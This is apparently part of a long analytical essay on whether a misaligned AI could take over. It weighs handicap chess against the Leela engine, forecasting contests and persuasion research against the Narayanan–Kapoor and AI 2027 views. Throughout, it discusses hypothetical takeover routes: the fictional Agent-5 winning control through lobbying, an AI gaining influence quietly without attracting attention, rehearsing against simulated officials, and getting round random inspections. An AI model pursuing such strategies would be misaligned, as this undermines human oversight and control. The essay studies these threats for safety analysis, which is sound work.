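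Scharfman replies that powerful people do use extreme intelligence, since they "hire all the physicists". Intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, because power also takes courage and goals. But a computer does not need courage, someone will give it goals, and it can hire people and other AIs. The physicists are an awkward example for this argument, because they built the atomic bomb and a president who could not have built one decided where to drop it. Narayanan and Kapoor hope for roughly this relationship between AI and people.

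Patel's argument is weaker for groups than for individuals, as he partly recognizes. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and considers this more likely than a single AI outwitting the world. A commenter on Patel's post objects that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI with the same goals would be a group like Britain's inventors. Amodei's country of geniuses is more like Britain than like Trevithick, but it would still need something like Britain's coal and ships, and its members would have to work for each other instead of for their various owners.

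Heylighen (2026) raises a different objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that no physical computer could work out the consequences of nearly every action open to it, an ability that many people who fear takeover assume a superintelligence would have. To choose the best action, a system would need a utility function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. Because the factors that affect a real-world outcome also affect one another, the system would have to consider combinations of factors instead of scoring each one separately. With just 100 yes-or-no factors there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more factors in the same time. This rapid growth in combinations is a form of what philosophers and AI researchers call the frame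 problem. Heylighen concludes that it also rules out the standard theory that an AI would seek power as a means to almost any goal.

The arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but an AI would only need to plan better than its opponents, using the same kinds of shortcuts. People cannot check all the combinations either, and some have still conquered their neighbors. Heylighen argues that language models learn a sense of what is relevant from human writing, which spares them most of the search. On his account, they also pick up human values this way and have no drive to dominate anyone. Those claims are about what an AI would want, so they do not limit what it could do if it wanted control.

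### What the two teams agree on

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), who include three of the people behind *AI 2027*, agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AIs will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They conclude that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned and should not give any AI enough power to cause a catastrophe. They say current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous because outsiders could not oversee it.

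The agreement covers much of what Narayanan and Kapoor had said about withholding power. In return, they concede that if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, the world would not be normal at all, and their view would have failed or stopped being useful. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and cheaper, and that can also learn, act on its own and coordinate as well as they do. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such a system within a decade, because they think it could emerge only through a long process of learning from the real world, not in a laboratory. They had already written in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

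The two sides still disagree about whether anything except alignment would hold back a superhuman system. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect other controls to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman. They think it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AIs, but only after rigorous proof that the systems are safe, which nobody is close to having. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls on deployment to keep working.

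A ban on autonomous control would have stopped the special economic zones, where an AI plans production by itself, but not Agent-5 in December 2027, when its formal role in government was still only to give advice. To stop Agent-5, officials would have had to limit how much they relied on its advice.

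## Handicap chess: how far skill makes up for missing pieces

Patel's complaint that games mislead people about power is fair for ordinary chess, where both players start with the same pieces. An AI that wanted control would start with much less than its opponents. Odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, are closer to that situation. They also have clear results, so people can check their guesses about how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

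### What a missing piece is worth

Traditionally, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. These values work best late in the game. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, by the team behind the free chess program Leela Chess Zero, estimates that at the start a knight is worth about 3 pawns, a rook about 4 and a queen about 8. The rook is worth less then because it begins in a corner, behind its own pawns.

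A player who is a knight ahead can win by trading pieces of equal value. The lead stays the same as both sides lose pieces, until the opponent has too few left to stop a pawn from crossing the board and becoming a queen. Even the most intelligent player who starts without a knight would therefore lose to a perfect opponent, and can win only if the opponent makes mistakes.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player who leads by *d* rating points has an expected score of *E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.76 with a 200-point lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead. International masters are typically rated around 2400 and grandmasters above 2500. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is rated about 2850.

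An extra piece is worth more rating points when the players are better. *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a 2023 article by the blogger titotal, quotes estimates by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who now helps to run Leela's odds programs. Kaufman thought a knight was worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player was an international master, about 600 when he played students rated around 1800, and perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds. Children lose pieces by accident so often that an extra knight seldom decides the game.

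### Knight odds against grandmasters

A few years ago, grandmasters won these games comfortably. *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024) lists four matches from 2020 to 2022 against versions of Komodo, a leading chess program, and the grandmasters won all four.

Leela was better at odds games than Komodo, but David Navara, then 65th in the world, still beat it convincingly in March 2024. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand and gave himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock. He won the first games so easily that he agreed to play with less thinking time.

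Later that year, Leela's developers trained a new version specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that it decisively beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at the time limit Komodo had used. In December it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. At three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, Navara had scored 4.5 out of 6, while Liang scored 2 out of 10, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). The samples are small, but the handicap and the opponent's strength had hardly changed, so most of the difference probably came from the program.

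Joel Benjamin then narrowly won a match of eight slow games in January 2025. He had an hour for each game, while Leela took only about a second per move. Kaufman called the last game "a miracle draw by Leela in a losing endgame" (quoted in Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In fast games, even the world's best players did far worse. Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, lost heavily within days of Benjamin's match, and Hikaru Nakamura later did too (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Nakamura's result was still unusually good compared with earlier results by players in the world's top 50, who had scored only 4 percent in 80 games (Kaufman, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*).

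The table gives the scores at knight odds, counting a draw as half a point.

| Date | Program | Grandmaster | Human's thinking time | Score (program–human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | 15 min + 10 s a move | 1–5 |
| 2021–2022 | Komodo Dragon | Wirig, Perelshteyn and Finegold | 15 min + 10 s | 7–14 |
| March 2024 | Leela, general version | David Navara | 3 to 5 min + 1 to 3 s | 3–7 |
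| Autumn 2024 | Leela, odds version | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela, odds version | Awonder Liang | 3 min + 2 s or longer | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Leela, odds version | Joel Benjamin | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Leela, odds version | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| By July 2025 | Leela, odds version | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |

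Most of these reports come from people who work on Leela and want it to do well, but the games themselves are public.

### Playing without a rook or a queen

The best evidence from slow games comes from a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025. Nineteen strong players faced the chess engine Leela, most of them starting with an extra rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The tournament offered prize money, and the organizers watched for cheating. Leela ran on home computers, moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen opponents at once.

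In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71 percent. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to a lead of about 155 points over its opponents, whose average rating was 2166. Leela therefore performed at about 2321 with one rook missing, slightly above the level of a FIDE Master, the title one step below international master. Many of the players were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings, in which case 2321 is too low. The Leela team estimates that an international master rated about 2400 would have an even chance against Leela at rook odds in slow games, as would a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 at knight odds.

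Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. The winners' figure is high partly because accuracy measures how much of their winning chances players give up, and someone who starts far ahead and wins cannot have given up much. The losses are more informative. These players mostly chose good moves, but Leela gradually wore down their advantage until one serious error made the game close, and a few smaller errors then lost it. The five human wins came from players who simplified into winning endgames.

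Giving up a queen for a knight is an even larger handicap. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games at these odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that with three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, eventually won 20–14 after a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second gave players over a minute per game on top of the original three.

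The chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that people make silly errors in fast games and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster playing blitz is about as good as a 2200-rated player with 30 minutes, so the results are still some evidence about slower play. The Jerusalem results are a better response to the objection, although they involve a smaller handicap. They also show how much time matters, since Leela had performed at about 2909 with the same rook missing in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, roughly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem.

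Leela's performance falls as the handicap grows. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated its strength in early 2024, before the special training, for games of roughly ten minutes or more. The estimated Lichess ratings were about 2800 without a knight, 2650 without a rook, 2250 at queen-for-knight odds and 1800 without a queen. Later versions are much stronger but also do worse with larger handicaps.

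*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorted a large number of later games by handicap, speed and the human's rating. The handicaps ranged from two missing knights to a missing queen and two missing rooks. The post also estimated the rating at which a human would have an even chance at each handicap, but warned that the estimates might be a couple of hundred points too high. One reason is that people who start winning tend to stop or ask for a harder challenge, while people who keep losing play on. Another is that many people copy Leela's fast pace and make more mistakes than they would against a person.

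### How Leela wins lost positions

A normal chess program chooses the move that is best if the opponent replies perfectly. This works well in an even game, but when the program is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies. The program then has no good way to choose between a position that any beginner could win and one in which a grandmaster might make a mistake.

Suppose a losing program can either trade queens or set a trap. Trading queens leads to a slow but certain loss. The trap loses faster if the opponent finds the one correct reply, but it wins if the opponent misses it, which might happen one time in three. A program that is designed to assume the correct reply will trade queens to delay the loss, so it will only set the trap if it is designed to allow for human error.

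Leela's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained the network, the part of the program that judges positions and suggests moves, on knight-odds games against another program that imitated strong human players. The network learned which positions people tend to misplay.

Yet searching longer could make Leela play worse. A chess program explores a tree of possible moves and replies, and the longer it searches, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies. A long search finds the reply that defeats a trap, so the program stops setting traps. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Ordinary search won 35 percent of games when it looked at 800 positions per move, but only 25 percent at 20,000.

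Joshi changed the program to search the two sides' moves differently. It still searches its own moves in full, but after looking at an opponent's position a few times, it fixes the probability of each reply, including the bad ones, and keeps those probabilities however much more it searches. The program therefore no longer assumes that its opponent searches as much as it does, and more searching helped again. It won 58 percent of games when searching 800 positions and 82 percent when searching 20,000.

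Leela also tends to avoid trades because, as Kaufman explains, it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. Having more pieces on the board also gives people more to overlook. But Sadler notes that Leela does trade when this leaves the opponent's remaining pieces with little room, and that it often gives up more pawns to restrict them further. This helps because an extra knight is not much of an advantage if it cannot move anywhere useful.

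An engine that starts with missing pieces can win only if its human opponent makes mistakes. In his posts in the queen-for-knight thread, Kaufman attributes human losses partly to blunders and partly to being gradually outplayed. At full queen odds, the human usually has to make at least one fairly obvious blunder to lose.

### The brains-versus-brawn experiment

Before these programs existed, titotal used handicap games to argue that intelligence would not necessarily beat superior resources. titotal, a casual player rated around 1100, played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with an estimated rating of 3549. By the Elo formula, titotal would be expected to score less than one point in a million even games. With an extra queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two extra bishops, titotal scored about even, but with an extra rook, it took about 50 games to win one.

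The article concluded that intelligence can never overcome a large enough difference in resources. If people caught a rogue AI early, they might have an advantage that large, because they would have the world's armies and the AI would still rely on people for electricity and servers.

The queen-odds result did not hold up, because Stockfish plays as though its opponent will find the best reply, which made it a poor test of what a better chess player could do without a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put its queen-odds program's rating at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit, far above titotal's level. A later reviewer on LessWrong called the main result of titotal's article "severely undermined" and voted against including the article in a collection of the year's best posts.

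Another reviewer suggested that Stockfish might be weak because its developers hadn't trained it on positions with a missing queen, or because it was pursuing the wrong goal, the best result against perfect replies. The reviewer couldn't tell which mattered more, because Leela's special training addressed both. Joshi's experiment supports the second explanation, because changing how the program searched greatly improved its results, but the first may matter too.

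A beginner can still beat a superhuman player with a large enough handicap, but the handicap needed is much larger than titotal's experiment suggested. A commenter on the LessWrong data who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess tried playing Leela without its bishops and knights, and won after about nine attempts. Those four pieces are worth 12 points, more than a queen.

### From the chessboard to a conflict with an AI

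Odds chess is good evidence that people underestimate what skill can do from a losing position. Nakamura, one of the world's best players, had already lost badly at knight odds, but he still expected an extra rook to help him more than it did. Much of the chess engine Leela's improvement came from learning to exploit human mistakes rather than from getting better at ordinary chess. So a system might seem unable to overcome a disadvantage because nobody had trained it to try.

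Handicap chess does not show how large a disadvantage an AI in a data center would face. Nobody knows whether depending on humans for electricity is more like missing a knight or missing everything but the king. Chess also requires both players to keep playing until the game ends, but if people noticed a hostile AI early enough, they could switch off its computers, however skilled it was.

Leela also had a great deal of practice. By December 2025, its odds programs had played more than a million games against people, and losing had no consequences for them. Its training opponent could imitate humans well because people have recorded enormous numbers of chess games, but there is no such record of attempted takeovers. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes a discussion of AI security, according to which human testers can try an attack, fail and learn from it, while an AI that failed might be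 caught and be unable to try again. The AI could rehearse against simulated officials, but it would not know how accurate the simulation was until it acted.

In a real conflict, even a draw would be good for the humans, because it would leave them in control. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, since Leela usually repeated moves when it was still far behind. Its developers could make it less likely to accept a draw, but it would then take more risks in positions it was already losing.

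Narayanan and Kapoor consider chess a misleading guide to most real tasks, because in chess a computer's speed leaves people little to contribute. The results partly support them. Extra time helps the weaker player more than the stronger one in odds games, and governments usually have more than three minutes to decide. But Leela still did well in Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes and it used very little time itself, so its advantage there cannot have come mainly from deciding faster under time pressure. An AI might also be able to choose a moment when people had to act quickly, which a chess player with a fixed clock cannot do.

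The opposite reply is that chess is too simple to show all that intelligence can do. Both players see the whole board, and pieces never change sides. Titotal, although skeptical of easy AI victories, lists real-world features that favor the more intelligent side: secret information, new technology, a wider choice of strategies and betrayal. A chess player with an extra rook also knows who the opponent is, while the officials in *AI 2027* do not know that they are in a contest.

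The beginner who beat Leela gave a reason to think more options do help the stronger player. Leela had only a queen, two rooks and a king behind its pawns, so it had few ways to create threats, and later in the game the beginner could examine nearly every move it might make. Leela would have been much harder to beat if both sides had had more pieces. This supports the principle of least privilege, because each restriction removes some possible attacks and makes the rest easier to check for.

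People who play Leela for prize money are not allowed to use a chess program. If they could, they would avoid most of the mistakes Leela needs to win, and would probably win with an extra knight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have this kind of help in real life, and titotal suggests that people might defeat a stronger AI with help from a weaker one they could control. A chess program is easy to trust because, unlike Agent-5, it has no goals that conflict with its user's.

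## Forecasting contests: is there a ceiling on predicting events?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans and especially teams with simple automated tools. They call the randomness in such events irreducible error, and they think trained people are already close to the limit it sets. They expect forecasting to differ from chess, which involves no chance and in which programs kept improving long after they had passed the best humans.

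Hardly anyone denies that there is a limit to predicting events, but people disagree about how far it lies above the best human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster's 70 percent predictions come true about 70 percent of the time. An AI that beat human forecasters only because it was better calibrated might therefore not count as evidence against their view.

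### The best possible score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a candidate a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses.

Suppose the candidate's true chance is 70 percent. A forecaster who says 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and one who says 60 percent has an expected score of 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Forecasters control only the last term, so even a perfect forecast, which makes that term zero, has an expected score of 0.21 in this example.

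Someone who knows nothing about the race and says 50 percent has an expected score of 0.25, only 0.04 worse than a perfect forecaster on this question. An expert whose forecast is already within five percentage points of the true probability could improve their expected score by at most 0.0025.

But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a secret poll has a three-in-four chance of showing that the candidate is 90 percent likely to win, and otherwise shows 10 percent. The average is still 70 percent, so forecasters who haven't seen the poll can't expect a score better than 0.21. Those who have seen it can expect 0.09, which no amount of skill could achieve without the poll's information.

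Information about the present also becomes less useful the further ahead one looks. In a chaotic system like Amodei's weather example, if errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. Politics has no fixed doubling time, but a close election can be decided by an illness or a storm that nobody could have foreseen months earlier. This limit affects particular events more than general tendencies, and many plans require knowing only the tendencies. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on March 3 still knows that winter will be colder than summer.

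### ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that expert political forecasters did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who did much better, called superforecasters, who are the usual human standard in this field. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench to compare superforecasters with AI systems. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and the other half come from prediction platforms, where people forecast or bet on questions such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

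ForecastBench converts the Brier score into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier). Always saying 50 percent scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that superforecasters were about a year of AI progress ahead and projected that AI would catch up in November. AI apparently caught up by July, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By October, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the best AI system scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning scored over 61.

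However, the humans and the AIs answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AIs answered later questions. ForecastBench adjusts for the difference in difficulty, but the institute admits that this method becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is particularly about teams. ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median answer, which provides some of the benefit of a group without the discussion.

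Another problem is that on questions from prediction platforms, both humans and AIs see a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than coin flips, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by copying the price.

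Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market, even though the market's score used prices ten days newer than those the superforecasters saw. This suggests that the crowd had not reached the limit of predictability in 2024 and that some people could predict better using public information. It doesn't show how much better anyone could do.

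The Financial Times tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and found it only as accurate as the market. Good Judgment points out that superforecasters beat both the AI and the market in September 2025, when they were 100 percent sure of a rate cut and the market's estimate was in the low 90s. One such success is weak evidence of better judgment. If the event happens, forecasting 100 percent instead of 92 improves the Brier score by only 0.0064, while a forecaster who says 100 percent and is wrong gets the worst possible score.

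### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer comparison. Professional forecasters ("Pros") and AI bots answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, and combined those of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer into another.

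The table shows the bot team's scores against the Pros. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a probability of 57 percent and the Pros gave it 70 percent. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
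|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros' advantage over the best bots has nearly disappeared, though a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1. Individually, nine of the ten Pros did better than every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

Contests of this size can't detect a small advantage. In spring, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' performance relative to the Pros ran from 4.9 points worse to 2.4 points better. With results this variable, narrowing the interval to plus or minus one point would take about 1,300 questions.

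Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which humans and bots compete individually on about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Early in the summer, forecasters on the site gave bots a 15 percent chance of winning the next Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading that Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

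### Whether the prediction has held

The prediction has held so far, because none of these contests shows AI to be clearly better than the best humans at forecasting geopolitical events. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, though "equal" fits the results better. The clearest exception is finance, where Preseen's bot beat every human in a specialized Metaculus contest, but that is not the kind of forecasting Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Even in economics, some results are close to a tie. The Czech central bank's model missed quarterly growth by 0.22 percentage points on average, and its economists missed by 0.21 (EconoTimes, *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts*, 2026).

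Both sides should expect a tie at this point. AI will catch up with humans in either case, then stop improving if humans are near the limit or go past them if they aren't. Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of their prediction. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The small change between the spring and summer contests is compatible with either outcome.

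Comparing human and AI forecasts is another way to check whether humans have reached the limit. When two forecasters disagree, the Brier score of their average forecast is better than the average of their two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. If one says 60 percent and the other says 80, averaging improves the score by 0.01. So if humans and AIs are equally accurate but often disagree, neither can be at the limit, because averaging their forecasts would beat both.

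AI systems and skilled human forecasters hardly disagree on some questions. Alexander asked how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. One AI system said 7 percent, another said 8.8, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10. Averaging the two AI forecasts would improve the score by less than 0.0001. Forecasters near the limit of what can be predicted would agree this closely, but so might forecasters who make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence.

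The strongest human opponents in the prediction are teams that discuss each question and use software, and no such team has yet faced the best bots in these contests. These teams would probably do somewhat better than the Pros, whose individual forecasts Metaculus combines. But according to de Neufville, top forecasters already use AI for research, so a strong human team would increasingly be a team of humans and AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome that, since they expect people to improve along with their tools. However, a win by such a team would be weaker evidence of what people could do against an AI that refused to help them.

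None of the bots is superhuman in the sense that matters for takeover. A system better than experts at nearly everything might notice patterns that neither humans nor current bots can see, but its possible gain on short-term public questions is limited. If superforecasters' estimates are typically ten percentage points from the true chance, a perfect forecaster would beat their Brier score by 0.01, about a quarter of the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench.

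### Private information

The contests use questions about public events, and the forecasters work mostly from public information. An AI inside a company or government might also have private data. Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, for example, has read the company's messages. Equally skilled superforecasters without those messages could do much worse.

Speed matters more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, because a faster reader has more information in practice, and how accurate a forecast can be depends on the forecaster's information. They could answer that people with the same data would forecast just as well. That might be true of a single document, but nobody can read every message in a large organization. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, and gives the example of Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Those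 results were public, but few competitors could have read them in the original language.

No public contest tests AI forecasting with private data, so the prediction gives little indication of how well an AI would forecast with such data. The obvious defense is to restrict what an AI can read, which would limit both its foresight and its ability to act.

### What better forecasts would buy

A small advantage in forecasting can be worth a lot if it applies to many separate decisions. Suppose a system wins even-money bets 55 percent of the time and stakes a tenth of its money on each, the fraction that makes its money grow fastest in the long run. It will typically have about 65 percent more money than it started with after 100 bets, and about 150 times as much after 1,000. But if it has to stake everything on a single bet, it has a 45 percent chance of losing it all.

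The bets also have to be independent. A thousand bets on the result of one election are really one large bet.

A founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes the story, but the founder said the system couldn't do it again because it had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. Stock markets are far larger, and another founder claimed to be beating them by 25 percent. Forecasting could give an AI useful amounts of money, but profits stop compounding once its bets are large enough to move prices or other traders catch up.

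Low cost may matter more than accuracy. The 7 percent forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8, and the system cited 212 sources. Alexander thinks a team of human superforecasters would have charged tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. Even if an AI never became more accurate than the humans, it could check a thousand steps of a plan, while a government would probably ask the humans about only the few most important ones.

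But checking a plan requires conditional forecasts, and AI is worse at these. A planner needs to know whether a minister would resign if a newspaper published a certain document, while an ordinary forecast only estimates whether the minister will resign. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think AI has been improving gradually but is still behind top superforecasters.

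Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. In Alexander's example, voters turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad. A forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win may then be correct, even though their victory would not be the cause. To study how well AIs handle this problem, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which someone planning a real takeover could not do.

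Forecasters also have trouble with events that have few precedents. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a group of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in November. Events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single miss proves little, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An AI takeover would have even fewer precedents than AI solving a Millennium Problem.

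### Influencing events and adapting to them

Forecasters in these contests are assumed not to affect the events they predict, but an AI with some power could make events more predictable by influencing them. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that the only way to be certain where someone will be tomorrow is to force them to go there. If an AI could raise a candidate's chance of winning from 70 to 95 percent, the best possible Brier score would fall from 0.21 to under 0.05, even if the AI's judgment didn't improve. How much influence an AI could have over people is a separate question.

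An AI's opponents can make events less predictable. If inspectors pick one day of the month at random to examine the AI's computers, even a perfect forecaster has only about a one in thirty chance of naming the day in advance. This works even if the inspectors aren't clever, as long as they draw the date in a way the AI can't observe or tamper with and then keep it secret.

An AI also needs less foresight if it can change its plan. Suppose a plan depends on ten events in a row, and the AI has a 70 percent chance of predicting each one correctly. If it must make all ten predictions at the start, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting them all right is less than 3 percent. If it can wait to see each event before choosing its next step, it needs only a workable response to each outcome. Sailors cross oceans this way, using forecasts that cover a few days and are updated each morning.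 The ceiling on long-range forecasting would therefore do little to stop an AI that was gradually gaining influence, provided it could keep its options open without attracting attention.

A ceiling on forecasting would matter much more for a step that the AI could not take back, such as an open attack. The outcome would depend on how people reacted over the following days in an unprecedented situation, and a wrong forecast might leave no chance to adjust. Good judgment would still help beforehand, because the AI could hold off if it estimated that its odds were poor.

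## Persuasion experiments: can AI talk people into giving up control?

An AI that can't foresee what officials will decide might still be able to change their minds. People who discuss this often have different claims in mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) presents experimental evidence that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversation. A much bolder claim is that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. The plot of *AI 2027* assumes only that an AI could gain control through ordinary lobbying.

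### Talking anyone into anything

The claim that an AI could talk people into giving up control is associated with the AI-box games, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in the early 2000s. One person plays an AI locked inside a computer, another plays its guard, and they talk by text. The guard can win simply by not giving in. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his coauthors find it amazing that any guard loses, and mention that in later games without Yudkowsky, the AI player won some and lost others.

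These games prove little because there were few of them, the players were volunteers who found the idea interesting, and a guard who gave in didn't release a real AI. In the best-known games, the players also kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can check what worked. Since a human played the AI, a win shows at most that a clever person can sometimes talk a willing player out of a resolution to keep the AI confined.

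In an appendix on "superpersuasion", *AI 2027* asks whether an AI could type something that makes a person betray their country, and answers "Well, maybe!" But Kokotajlo and his coauthors aren't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person, so they left it out of the story. The story's AI, Agent-5, instead lobbies as a company would, with some advantages no human lobbyist has. Its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. Many important people already believe the case for trusting it, and they are also preoccupied with voters, jobs, the opposition party and China.

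The scenario makes a modest assumption about persuasion, since Agent-5 needs only a typical corporate lobbyist's skill at politics. But it also assumes that Agent-5 gives very good advice. Typical lobbyists win tax breaks, usually against rival lobbyists, and don't get control of weapons production. Officials give Agent-5 much more power than that because its advice works and they have no equally good adviser.

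### The predicted ceiling

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their prediction about forecasting to persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think trained people are close to the limit set by chance in both tasks.

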